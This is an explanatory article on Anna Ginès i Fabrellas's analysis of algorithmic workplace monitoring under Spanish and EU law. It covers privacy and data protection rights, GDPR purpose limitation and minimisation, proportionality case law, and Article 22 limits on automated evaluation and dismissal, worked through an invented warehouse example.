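# Anna Ginès i Fabrellas on algorithmic workplace surveillance and data protection

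## Who Anna Ginès i Fabrellas is and how she describes algorithmic surveillance

Anna Ginès i Fabrellas is a labour law scholar in Barcelona who studies what happens to workers' rights when employers use software to watch, score and manage people. She is an associate professor in the law department of Esade, part of Universitat Ramon Llull, and was director of Esade's Institute for Labor Studies as of June 2026, according to Esade's *Opening the black box* (2026). She has led two publicly funded projects in the field. Esade's *LABORAlgorithm* project ran from January 2019 to December 2022 and examined how the law should treat big data, artificial intelligence and algorithms in decisions on hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. DigitalWORK, which she leads with Raquel Serrano Olivares of the University of Barcelona, runs from September 2024 to August 2027 and covers digital work more broadly.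 According to Esade's *DigitalWORK*, the project starts from the premise that existing rules are fragmented because they began from data protection and lack specific labour regulation. Much of her writing on algorithms concerns discrimination, and her 2024 account of surveillance appears in an article on biased hiring systems.

### Control, algorithmic management and two separate rights

Employers in Spain have the authority to direct work and to check that workers do it. Lawyers call the checking the power of control. It is based on article 20 of the Workers' Statute, Spain's basic employment law, and covers both a foreman walking the shop floor and software that logs every keystroke. Woolston (2026), in *Con la IA, las empresas tienen más opciones*, counts such software among the means of control that AI has multiplied. The worker's privacy is one limit on this power. According to *Vigilancia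 y control de los trabajadores y derecho a la intimidad*, respect for privacy separates lawful from unlawful evidence, so an employer who oversteps may be unable to use that evidence if the worker challenges the decision in court.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or end people's work, with or without a human manager's involvement. Ginès i Fabrellas (2024) writes in *Analítica de personas y discriminación algorítmica en procesos de selección y contratación* that digital platforms pioneered it. Companies such as Glovo, Deliveroo and Uber have used location, customer ratings, hours connected, orders refused and availability at peak times to allocate orders and time slots. Riders who score well get more work and first pick of the slots. Uber automatically disconnected people whose rating fell below 4.5. She regards using past activity to decide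 future work as a form of the subordination that defines employment, a view Spain's Supreme Court confirmed in September 2020.

The practice then spread to ordinary companies. Her main example is Amazon. According to press reports from 2019, the company measured how many boxes each warehouse worker packed and how fast, and automatically warned or even dismissed people who fell below a threshold. She also cites a worldwide survey by the consultancy Mercer, in which the use of "people analytics" (software that evaluates candidates and staff from data about them) rose from 10% in 2016 to 39% in 2020. Those figures are old and cover a wide range of tools.

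This kind of surveillance affects two fundamental rights that Spanish law treats as separate, privacy and data protection. Article 18.1 of the Constitution guarantees honour, personal and family privacy, and control of one's own image. Article 18.4 adds, in the government's English text (La Moncloa, *Part I Fundamental Rights and Duties*), that "the law shall restrict the use of data processing" to protect honour, privacy and the full exercise of citizens' rights. The Constitutional Court treats Article 18.4 as the basis of a separate right to data protection.

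The Court gave its reasons in ruling 292/2000 (BOE, 2001), which decided the Ombudsman's challenge to parts of Spain's 1999 data protection law. People may not know what data about them a file contains, or whether anyone has passed the data on and for what purpose. The right to privacy protects them against intrusion into their personal and family life, but it is of limited help when they do not know how their data are being used. Data protection therefore gives people legal powers over whoever holds their data, including the power to object if the data are used for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting them. It also covers personal data that are not intimate.

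Two of the earlier cases that the Court recalled came from workplaces and illustrate the difference. In one, a company used its union membership records to dock workers' pay during a strike the union had called. The company already had the information, but it was wrong to reuse it for this purpose. In the other, a bank kept workers' medical diagnoses in a computer file on sick leave without legal authority or their express consent, and refused one worker's request to delete his.

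### How automated decisions produce surveillance

Ginès i Fabrellas argues that a company that automates its decisions about people will end up watching them more closely, whether or not it intended to. In *El derecho a conocer el algoritmo* (2021), an editorial on Spain's new law for delivery riders, she writes that profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person) and automated decisions need a great deal of data, and that extracting it considerably enlarges the employer's capacity to monitor, which seriously threatens privacy. She lists this threat first among four risks. The others are that people may not know what the company infers about them, that biased data lead to discrimination, and that companies may hide behind systems they do not understand themselves.

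The 2024 article explains that developers train a model to find statistical patterns in large volumes of data, and the company then uses those patterns to predict how people will behave. At work, the data can come from CVs, job interviews, a worker's digital activity, location systems, wearable sensors, and health or fitness apps, and several of these sources also cover life outside work. Ginès i Fabrellas sees the trend as part of what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. She doubts that data collection on this scale can comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which allows companies to process only the data they need and bars them from reusing it for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for.

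Ginès i Fabrellas writes that monitoring is intrinsic to automated decision systems. Software that assigns tasks, sets pay or proposes promotions has to evaluate workers continuously because it bases its decisions on those evaluations. A delivery platform that wants to give the best slots to its most available riders must record when each rider connects and what they turn down. The records exist even if nobody at the company thought of the system as a means of control. She raises this while discussing health, since constant measurement can push people to work harder and faster.

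Algorithmic systems need data both to train the model and to run it. Training takes large amounts of data, but those data need not come from the employer's own staff. Ginès i Fabrellas points out in Esade's 2026 article that many companies buy their algorithms instead of designing them. For such a company, the extra monitoring comes mainly from running the system. Her argument is therefore strong for software that makes repeated decisions, such as a shift allocator or a productivity tracker, and weaker for a tool that sorts a pile of CVs once. She reasons from how the systems work and from other legal scholars, among them Jeremias Adams-Prassl and Valerio De Stefano, and does not offer measurements of how much monitoring grew in companies that adopted such systems.

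Predictive models open a real *ventana indiscreta* for the employer, she writes, because they can infer still more personal information than workers have made available. The phrase literally means "indiscreet window" and is the Spanish title of Hitchcock's *Rear Window*. In hiring, for example, an employer would like to know whether a candidate works hard, takes criticism well or can lead a team, but usually cannot observe any of this. So it buys a system that predicts those traits from things it can observe. In one game by the company Pymetrics, balloons swell on the screen and earn the player money until they burst. Orange and yellow balloons burst earlier than blue ones. The game measures learning speed, attention and attitude to risk by how quickly a candidate learns to cash in at the right moment.

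The same technique can reveal facts that an employer should not know. Ginès i Fabrellas writes that activity on social networks can be used to predict sex, sexual orientation, racial origin, political opinions, age, intelligence, drug use and family background. Citing the philosopher Carissa Véliz, she adds that models can make predictions even about people who share nothing online, on the premise that people with certain characteristics in common will have the same preferences or behave in the same way. This aggravates the difficulty that the Constitutional Court saw in 2000, because a worker who does not know what is in her file cannot identify inferred facts by recalling what she handed over.

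### The 2013 study and what came after it

She relies on Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, for the list of predictable traits. They studied 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used the Facebook application myPersonality and shared their profiles, their "Likes" and, in smaller groups, the results of psychological tests and surveys. The researchers built a table showing which of 55,814 Likes each user had, and used singular value decomposition to compress the Likes into 100 components (30 for a few traits with less data). They then fitted ordinary regression models to these components and tested them on users whose data had not been used to fit them.

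| What the model predicted | Result |
|---|---|
| African American or white American | 0.95 (AUC) |
| Male or female | 0.93 (AUC) |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 0.88 (AUC) |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 (AUC) |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 (AUC) |
| Lesbian or heterosexual, women | 0.75 (AUC) |
| Relationship status and substance use | 0.65 to 0.73 (AUC) |
| Whether the user's parents separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 (AUC) |
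| Age | 0.75 (correlation) |
| Openness, a personality trait | 0.43 (correlation) |
| Intelligence | 0.39 (correlation) |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.17 (correlation) |

Few of the predictions were based on likes that directly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular, seemingly neutral items. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

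An AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.88 means that if one picks a gay man and a heterosexual man at random from the sample, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. It does not mean that the model is right about 88% of individual men. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. Suppose an employer ran the model on 1,000 such men and set the cut-off so that it caught 80% of the gay men and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.88 allows. The model would flag about 34 gay men and 191 heterosexual men, so about 85% of the men it flagged would be heterosexual. The personality results are also modest. As *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes, a correlation of 0.40 means that the Likes and the test share 16% of their variance.

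The study dates from a time when Facebook Likes were public by default. Later researchers extended it to other traits and other kinds of data. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43, and named salary negotiations as one setting where such information would be useful. Large language models have since made such inferences easier. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), they infer attributes such as location, age and income from ordinary text more accurately and on a larger scale than older methods, and they can also do it from images. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), off-the-shelf models recovered private attributes from only the advertisements a person had been shown, which comes close to Véliz's case of people who share nothing.

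In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), simple classifiers often beat a naive guess at the personality type, country or gender of Reddit users, but the results varied considerably by forum and trait. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) cautions more generally that many tests of profiling by language models use clean, curated material that deliberately contains sensitive clues, whereas real activity is noisy and may have little to do with personal attributes.

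None of this work took place inside an employment relationship, and we can learn little about one from the 2013 study. Its subjects were volunteers, about 26 years old on average. Nobody predicted their job performance, and no employer acted on the results. The study also cannot support the claim about people who disclose nothing, because everyone in it had a record of Likes. Ginès i Fabrellas has only Véliz's argument for that claim.

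The nearest workplace evidence comes from Robles-Granda, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Jointly Predicting Job Performance, Personality, Cognitive Ability, Affect, and Well-Being*. They followed 757 office and professional workers across the United States using a fitness wristband, a phone app, location beacons at home and at work, and Facebook data. From these they predicted 19 measures, including anxiety, sleep, alcohol use and job performance, better than their comparison models did. So data from workers' daily lives contain some information about their health and state of mind. But the participants had joined a research project, and both measures of how well they did their core tasks were self-ratings. The researchers warn that such self-perceptions are hard to predict from wearables, even in small samples at a single type of workplace.

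Her concern still applies when the predictions are inaccurate, however. Kosinski and colleagues observed that a prediction could endanger someone even if it was wrong, and a rejected candidate is no better off because the model was mistaken. Ginès i Fabrellas cites a test by the journalist Hilke Schellmann in which an interview-scoring system gave high marks to someone reading a Wikipedia entry aloud in a language the system was not built for. The evidence does weaken the picture of an employer who sees everything, because in many cases the employer will be treating a guess as a fact.

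### The benefits she accepts

Ginès i Fabrellas does not oppose the technology itself. In the 2021 editorial she wrote that it undoubtedly has advantages, because companies can make decisions about people quickly, effectively and at lower cost. In the 2024 article she adds that it can greatly simplify a selection process with thousands of candidates, but that the same tools also bring in more applications to process. She is more reserved about the claim that algorithms are objective, which she reports as something their promoters allege.

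She goes further on safety, calling AI a potential "great ally". Digital sensors can reduce or even eliminate dangerous situations, and data on accidents, occupational illness and absence can reveal risks that a company had missed. But she also lists wearable sensors among the sources for automated decisions, so a device that protects a worker can feed data to the system that scores that worker. In *Millorament humà en l'àmbit laboral* (2026), researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya similarly conclude that wearables can make work safer but can also threaten privacy. Ginès i Fabrellas thinks no benefit is enough to justify a few tools. She told Esade's *Algorithms and discrimination in the workplace* that facial and emotion recognition should not be authorised in employment at all.

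## Checking whether an employer may monitor workers

Employers in Spain may monitor work, but they must comply with several laws. The GDPR applies whenever an employer handles workers' personal data. Its article 88 allows member states to add more specific rules for employment, and Spain did so in its 2018 law on data protection and digital rights. That law also added article 20 bis to the Workers' Statute, which gives workers a right to digital disconnection and a right to privacy when they use the employer's digital devices and when the employer uses cameras or location tracking. Article 20 bis leaves the details to data protection legislation. Baz Rodríguez (2019), in *Protección de datos y garantía de los derechos digitales laborales*, takes this to mean all data protection law, including the GDPR, not just the few articles of the 2018 law that deal with work. If he is right, an employer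 who follows the specific rule on cameras must still comply with the general principles.

In an invented example, a company runs a warehouse with 60 workers. Each worker logs in to a handheld scanner, which records every parcel, the time and the bay. The company has told staff that it uses these logs to manage stock. A year later, a manager proposes to rate workers by how many parcels they scan per hour. She also wants to use the scanners' location signal during breaks to see where people go and who comes back late.

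### A lawful basis and a stated purpose

The employer first needs a lawful basis, one of the six grounds on which article 6 of the GDPR permits the use of personal data. Consent is one of them. The others that matter most for monitoring apply when the employer needs the data to perform the contract, to comply with a legal obligation, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the worker's rights do not override.

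Consent is a weak basis for monitoring workers because it must be freely given, and people who depend on their wages can rarely refuse. *Viejas y nuevas obligaciones en materia de control del tiempo de trabajo* (Ginès i Fabrellas and Peña Moncho, 2020) discusses a September 2015 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a contract clause that let a company send work communications to employees' own phones or email addresses. The Court reasoned that a worker, as the weaker party, could feel forced to accept the clause. Workers can also withdraw consent at any time, so 60 signed forms would not give the warehouse a secure basis for rating anyone.

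The company has a stronger argument that it has a legitimate interest in knowing whether people do their work, which article 20.3 of the Workers' Statute recognises as a power of control. But this ground covers only necessary monitoring, and the employer must weigh its interest against the workers' rights. Whether the employer may monitor workers therefore depends mostly on the remaining checks.

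Purpose limitation is the first serious obstacle to the manager's plan. The company collected the logs to manage stock, and it may reuse them only for a compatible purpose. Article 6 of the GDPR lists what to consider, including the link between the two purposes, the context in which the company collected the data and the consequences for the person. Both uses concern the movement of parcels. But a stock error leads to a recount, while a worker with a poor rating could lose a bonus or a job, and nobody told the workers to expect that. The case resembles the one in which a company reused union membership records to dock strikers' pay. The company probably cannot rate anyone on the past year's logs. It could announce a new purpose and collect data for it from then on, if the plan passes the other checks.

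### Data minimisation and the needs of AI systems

Under data minimisation, the company may process only the data it needs for its stated purpose. To manage stock, it needs to record the parcel, the time and the bay. It may also need to keep the worker's login for a while to trace mistakes, but probably not for a year. To rate workers on speed, it would need daily or hourly totals, and a second-by-second record of each worker's movements would go well beyond that.

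Training an AI system requires so much data that it seems to Ginès i Fabrellas incompatible with the GDPR's principles of data minimisation and purpose limitation. A developer looking for patterns does not know in advance which data will predict performance, and so has a reason to collect as much as possible and decide later what it is for.

The GDPR sets no maximum on the volume of data. A developer may use a large dataset if it can show that a smaller or less personal one would not do the job. Many workplace systems also need no broad training. A rule that flags anyone who scans fewer than 55 parcels an hour needs only the number of scans and the time. Her objection is therefore strongest against a model trained on emails, location, CVs and sick leave together in the hope that something will prove useful. If the warehouse company uses a simple rate, the objection about volume has little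 force, but the objection about purpose remains.

The GDPR generally treats further use of personal data for statistics as compatible with the original purpose. This gives developers little help at work, because the GDPR's recitals exclude statistics that support decisions about a particular person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted in a 2024 opinion on AI models that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training on personal data. But it told developers to consider whether they could achieve the same result with less of it.

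The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but Ginès i Fabrellas warns that people in anonymised data can become identifiable again when someone combines it with another database. Suppose the warehouse deletes the names from its logs but keeps the shift times. If only one person worked early on Monday, late on Tuesday and not at all on Wednesday, anyone with the rota can tell which parcels that person handled. The logs are still personal data for the employer, who has the rota, but may not be for an outside developer who has no means of obtaining it. Totals for the whole warehouse would be much safer, but they cannot be used to rate individuals.

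### The proportionality test

Monitoring that limits a fundamental right must also pass the Spanish courts' proportionality test. The measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary (no milder measure would work as well) and balanced (its benefits outweigh its harm). González Rodríguez (2021), in *Los derechos fundamentales como límite difuso al control tecnológico*, adds that the employer first needs a justification. In practice this has usually been a suspicion of misconduct, though he does not think suspicion is always required. A measure that fails any step violates the worker's rights.

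The European Court of Human Rights asks similar but more detailed questions, which it set out in *Bărbulescu v Romania* in 2017. The employer of Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. It recorded his messages for several days, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

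The Strasbourg court found that the national courts had failed to protect the worker's private life. They had not established whether the company told him in advance that it might monitor him and read his messages, and had not properly examined why it needed to do so or whether it could have done something less intrusive. National courts should also consider how extensive the monitoring was, what consequences it had and what safeguards the worker had. Banning private messages does not automatically entitle an employer to read them.

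Spain's Supreme Court applied the necessity step to location tracking in its 2021 Telepizza ruling. The pizza chain required delivery workers to install an app on their own phones so that the company and its customers could follow each order. The Court confirmed that the scheme was void. Telepizza had a legitimate aim, but it could have put GPS devices on the motorbikes instead of making workers use their own phones, and it had not informed the workers properly.

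In the warehouse, counting parcels is a suitable way to measure speed. It is less suitable for measuring good work, because someone who handles heavy or damaged parcels will scan fewer. The company would also have to explain why supervisors, or totals for each team, would not be enough. The plan to track breaks is much harder to defend. To find out who returns late, the company can record when each break starts and ends, without knowing who went to the toilet or sat with the union delegate.

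### Prior information and the rules for each tool

The 2018 law contains five articles on digital rights at work. They do not replace the checks above.

| Article | Subject | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | Digital devices | The employer may access content on devices it provides only to check that workers meet their obligations or to protect the devices. It must set rules for their use, involve workers' representatives in drafting them and inform workers. If it allows private use, it must specify which uses and protect privacy. |
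| 88 | Disconnection | Workers have a right to disconnect outside working time. The employer must write an internal policy after hearing their representatives. |
| 89 | Cameras and sound | The employer must give clear prior information about cameras. It may not record in changing rooms, toilets, canteens or similar places. It may record sound only where there are significant safety risks. |
| 90 | Geolocation | The employer must tell workers and any representatives in advance that the devices exist and how they work, and inform workers of their data rights. |
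| 91 | Collective agreements | Agreements may add further guarantees. |

Article 91 favours workers because it refers to additional guarantees. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a German case in December 2024 that a workplace agreement on employee data must comply with the GDPR's general requirements. So the warehouse could not make an unnecessary tracking system lawful by getting the works council to agree to it.

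González Rodríguez welcomes the 2018 law but considers it imprecise and incomplete. The law constantly refers to privacy, although monitoring can also affect data protection, the secrecy of communications, the right to strike and freedom of association. He also lists hidden monitoring among its omissions.

Courts have had to fill that gap. In *López Ribalda v Spain*, a supermarket near Barcelona with stock losses that reached more than €20,000 a month installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones over the tills. After ten days, it had footage of several employees stealing. In 2019, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation because the company had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and large losses, filmed a limited area that was open to the public, and stopped quickly. The judges upheld the duty to inform, ruling that only an overriding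 interest could justify not telling workers and that a slight suspicion would not be enough.

Article 89 has its own narrower exception. If a camera captures a worker committing a flagrant unlawful act, a general sign announcing the cameras can satisfy the duty to inform. The Constitutional Court relied on this exception in ruling 119/2022 to allow video evidence of a worker handing over company goods for cash. The company had displayed a sign but had not specifically told staff that it might use the footage against them. The exception does little to help the warehouse manager, because it concerns cameras and scanning slowly is not an unlawful act. The company would have to tell workers before using the scanners' location to supervise them.

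The last check is an impact assessment, which article 35 of the GDPR requires before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The employer has to describe the system, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to workers and say how it will reduce them. In their guidelines, the European data protection authorities advise an assessment in most cases that meet two of their risk criteria. The warehouse plan would meet at least three, because it scores people, monitors them systematically and concerns employees, whom the authorities treat as vulnerable. The company should do the assessment before it switches on the ratings, while it can still change the design.

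### Working time, breaks and the Glovo fine

Some monitoring is compulsory. Since 2019, article 34.9 of the Workers' Statute has required companies to record each worker's daily start and finish times. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states must require an objective, reliable and accessible system for measuring daily working time. According to Cámara Botía in *Tiempo de trabajo y salud laboral*, the Spanish legislator was mainly concerned with irregular overtime, whereas EU law emphasises limiting hours and protecting health.

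Ginès i Fabrellas and Peña Moncho argue in their 2020 article that employers already had a general duty to control working time, because they had to protect health, respect the limits on hours and pay people for the time they worked. The Supreme Court had decided in 2017 that this duty did not require a daily record. They say the employer must watch for people who work too much as well as those who work too little. They cite a 2016 ruling from Castile and León that did not let a company use a teleworker's privacy as an excuse for failing to control his hours. Privacy was the worker's right, and the company could have checked when he was connected to its network.

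The authors accept recording methods ranging from paper sheets to fingerprints and location systems, as long as the employer respects fundamental rights. Fingerprints are now risky, however, because the Spanish data protection authority issued guidance in November 2023 that treats biometric clocking-in as processing of specially protected data. The authority found that the current working-time rules do not sufficiently authorise it.

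The government has been trying to replace the 2019 rules, with little success. In July 2026 the labour and economy ministries agreed on how to answer objections from the Council of State, the government's advisory body, and planned to move ahead in September, according to RTVE's *El Gobierno tramitará la reforma del registro horario en septiembre* (2026). The prime minister then called an election for 29 November. The government could still have approved the reform, because a royal decree does not need parliament, as Murcia explained in *UGT pide al Gobierno aprobar el nuevo registro horario* (2026). On 18 November the labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, blamed her Socialist coalition partners for the delay, Murcia reported in *Yolanda Díaz arremete contra el PSOE por el registro horario* (2026). A week later, El Plural's *El Gobierno se deja una larga lista de medidas laborales pendientes* (2026)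 still listed the reform as pending, so the 2019 duty remained in place.

A duty to record hours does not justify tracking people during breaks. Ginès i Fabrellas and Peña Moncho accept that an employer keeps some authority over workers who take their break on its premises and can, for example, enforce a ban on personal use of company computers. But they conclude that the employer cannot intrude on workers' private lives to make sure they use their rest time to rest. They do not discuss a case like the warehouse, but the same limit would seem to rule out using a scanner to track someone around the building during a break.

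In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €5 million. According to The Progressive Post's *Reclaiming workers’ rights in the age of AI*, the company tracked riders outside their shifts, kept hidden performance scores and shared detailed monitoring data with third parties. The authority found that the app sent location data while running in the background and, until August 2023, even when it was not active. The company had broken the GDPR and Italian labour law, which requires a union agreement or official authorisation before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor workers remotely.

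Glovo could argue that it needed to know where a rider was during a delivery, but it is hard to see why it needed to know this when the rider was off duty. The warehouse plan is less extreme, since the tracking would happen on the premises and end with the shift, but it has the same weakness because the company would be using a work device to collect information about workers when they were not working.

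### Monitoring as a health risk

Ginès i Fabrellas also treats monitoring as a question of occupational health. When software measures productivity, people may work faster and have more accidents or suffer more strain. She sees the same danger in software that allocates tasks or sets pay, since monitoring is built into it. She adds psychosocial risks, meaning risks to mental health from how work is organised. Workers may fear losing their jobs, feel that they have no private space or lose control over how they do their work. If they do not know how the system scores them, they cannot tell how to get a good score.

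In their 2023 article *Derecho a la desconexión y prevención de riesgos laborales*, Ginès i Fabrellas and Peña Moncho use the term "digital whip" for the pressure workers feel when technology monitors and evaluates them. They draw on a 2021 book they wrote with Manuel Luque Parra, in which they found that the risks of telework depend on how much of it a person does and for how long. They call telework intense when it takes up more than 70% of working time, and consider a good disconnection policy essential in those cases.

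That policy, in their view, must do more than allow people to ignore messages. The company must stop contacting them outside working hours and take steps to stop colleagues doing so, for example by blocking emails. Francisco Trujillo Pons, another legal scholar, reads article 88 as letting workers choose whether to respond, and finds no ban on sending the message. The stricter reading has some support in a National High Court ruling of March 2022, which held that the right to disconnect limits the use of work communications during rest periods. The court also struck down a contract clause that let a company contact teleworkers for "justified urgency", because the employer could not set such exceptions alone.

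The evidence suggests that monitoring harms workers, but much of it does not isolate the effect of monitoring. Ginès i Fabrellas cites press reports that Amazon warehouses had higher injury rates than others in the sector and that workers skipped toilet breaks to keep up. One of those reports compared warehouses with and without robots, which change the work in other ways too. In Esade's *Under pressure from the algorithm*, Uma Rani, an economist at the International Labour Organization, describes workers in car factories in Argentina and Malaysia who feared losing their temporary contracts if they fell behind. Their insecure contracts may explain much of that fear. Still, monitoring could plausibly cause harm, and an employer has a duty to prevent risks even without proof that someone has already been hurt.

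Employers may want to respond to these risks with more monitoring, such as cameras marketed as stress detectors. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Progressive Post calls the exception a major loophole. Ginès i Fabrellas wants a broader ban that would also cover facial recognition at work. The current ban does not cover systems that detect only physical tiredness, because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act. An employer would still have to put such a system through all the checks in data protection law.

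Article 14 of Spain's law on occupational risks requires employers to take the measures needed to protect workers' health. Ginès i Fabrellas and Peña Moncho rely on this general duty to argue for effective disconnection, and it also applies to the pace of work. Suppose the warehouse sets a minimum of 55 parcels an hour. A worker who scans one parcel a minute exceeds that, but if he spends ten minutes in the toilet, he will scan only 50 and the system will flag him. A California law of 2021, which Ginès i Fabrellas cites, bars warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking meal, rest or toilet breaks, including the time to walk to the toilet and back. Spain's general duty is less specific, but it gives the company good reason to leave such pauses out of the calculation and to test the target for safety before applying it.

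## Checking whether software may evaluate or dismiss a worker

Suppose the warehouse company has dropped its plan to track breaks, has told workers about the new purpose and collects only the data it needs. It now wants software to score each worker every month:

Score = 0.5 × speed + 0.3 × peak-hour availability + 0.2 × accuracy

Each component runs from 0 to 100, and a total score below 70 triggers a written warning. A worker with 60 for speed, 80 for availability and 95 for accuracy scores 30 + 24 + 19 = 73. If her availability falls to 60 the next month, she scores 67 and the software prepares a warning, although she worked as fast and as accurately as before. Perfect accuracy would add only one point, so to reach 70 she would have to raise her speed to 66 or her availability to 70.

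An employer that collects data lawfully may still be barred from letting software evaluate or dismiss a worker. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes about them, with or without profiling, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ginès i Fabrellas reads this right as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if no worker objects. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed that reading in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An employer can check its system by asking five questions in order.

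| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there a decision about a person? | Article 22 does not apply. |
| Is it based solely on automated processing? | Article 22 does not apply. |
| Does it have legal or similarly significant effects? | Article 22 does not apply. |
| Does an exception cover it (contract, law or explicit consent)? | The employer may not automate the decision. |
| Are the required safeguards in place? | The employer may not rely on the exception. |

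### Whether a score is a decision

The warehouse manager might argue that the score is only information and that the company takes its decision when it issues the warning. SCHUFA made a similar argument. A woman who had been refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on a negative assessment of her asked the agency how it had assessed her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but not the weights, and said that its customers took the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

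The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling applies well to the warehouse if an outside supplier calculates the scores and the supervisor relies on them. It applies less clearly if the company calculates the scores itself, because the same employer then holds the formula and issues the warning. But the Court interpreted "decision" broadly, and a score that almost always leads to a warning is hard to describe as mere information. The judges did not define how strongly someone must rely on a score. The ruling would be much harder to apply to a supervisor who looks into every case and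 cancels half of the warnings.

The company could also point out that people designed the formula. De la Iglesia Aza (2025) observes in *El control del poder del algoritmo* that programmers make human decisions at the outset about how an algorithm will find its solutions, and choosing the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is one such decision. But Article 22 concerns the decision about a particular worker, and nobody was considering her when they chose the weights.

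### What makes human review real

Article 22 still applies if a supervisor approves all the software's warnings without reading them. In May 2022 Spain's labour ministry published *Algorithmic information in the workplace*, a guide by a committee of experts. In it, Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues (2022) write that human intervention counts only if the person has competence and authority over the decision and knows all the available information. If that person merely replicates the algorithm's decision, the decision is fully automated.

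The guide does not bind the courts, but the European data protection authorities take the same position in guidelines that Ginès i Fabrellas cites. They add that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The warehouse supervisor may have the authority to cancel a warning, but he never does and knows nothing about the case.

A real review of the worker who scored 67 would start with the reason for the drop. She may have refused peak-hour shifts for no particular reason, or she may have been ill, on strike or looking after a child. The formula treats all of these alike. In December 2020, a court in Bologna found a similar problem in Deliveroo's ranking of riders, which it ruled discriminatory. Riders who missed a booked session lost priority whatever the reason, which put strikers at a disadvantage. The warehouse supervisor would need to see the three components, speak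 to the worker, and be free to cancel the warning without justifying the decision to the software's owner. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, the people who monitor or apply such a system also need training to understand its logic.

A supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each case is harder to judge. If he approved 40 warnings out of 40, the score may have been right every time, or he may have stopped thinking about it. The company would need records of what he looked at and why he agreed. Even conscientious reviewers may not help much. In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight such policies expect. Green studied government, but a supervisor with a full shift to run is unlikely to do better.

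The review also has to cover everyone the software affects. Ginès i Fabrellas gives the example of a selection process in which software ranks the candidates and the company interviews those at the top. She regards the first stage as a fully automated decision because no human considered the candidates who weren't interviewed. The same would be true if the warehouse software picked the ten highest scorers for the best shifts and a supervisor then divided the shifts among them, because software alone would have excluded the other 50 workers.

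In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human review in a case drivers had brought against Uber. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. It said its staff had investigated, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. An employer that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove it.

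### The older Uber and Amazon examples

Ginès i Fabrellas's examples of automatic dismissal are older and have weaker evidence behind them. She cites her 2021 book for Uber's practice of disconnecting drivers whose rating fell below 4.5, and by 2024 she was describing the practice in the past tense. Uber has since published guidelines referring to minimum ratings that vary by city, so 4.5 is not a current general rule. She warns in a footnote that platforms keep changing how they operate in response to the market and the courts.

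Ginès i Fabrellas relies on an April 2019 report by Colin Lecher in The Verge for her Amazon example. The report drew on documents about a Baltimore warehouse where Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. A lawyer for Amazon had written that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override it. Under Article 22, a power to override that nobody uses would not be enough human involvement, but the GDPR did not apply in Baltimore. The report shows that a large employer could run such a system in the late 2010s, but it is not evidence of what Amazon does in Spain today.

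### Which effects are serious enough

A dismissal ends a contract, so it has legal effects. In *Do riders have the right to know the algorithm?*, an undated Esade article, Ginès i Fabrellas describes automatic disconnection from a platform as dismissal. She also includes decisions about access to employment and pay among those with sufficiently serious effects. Dutch courts have also considered effects on income. In a second Uber case in April 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court found that automated ride allocation and fare-setting significantly affected drivers. Ola, another ride-hailing company, lost on a similar point over automatic deductions from drivers' earnings.

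It is less clear whether Article 22 covers the warehouse warning. In Spain a formal written warning can be a disciplinary sanction, which has legal effects and which the worker may challenge in court. A message that only tells her she scored 67 would normally have no legal effects. But if three such messages lead to dismissal, or if workers who score below 70 lose their choice of shifts, the company cannot avoid Article 22 by calling the messages feedback.

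### The exceptions and the safeguards

An employer may automate a decision with serious effects if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract. In Esade's article, Ginès i Fabrellas reads this exception broadly, writing that companies can fully automate hiring, task allocation and promotion because this is considered necessary for the contract. In 2024 she is more cautious, writing only that the exception "could" apply to employment.

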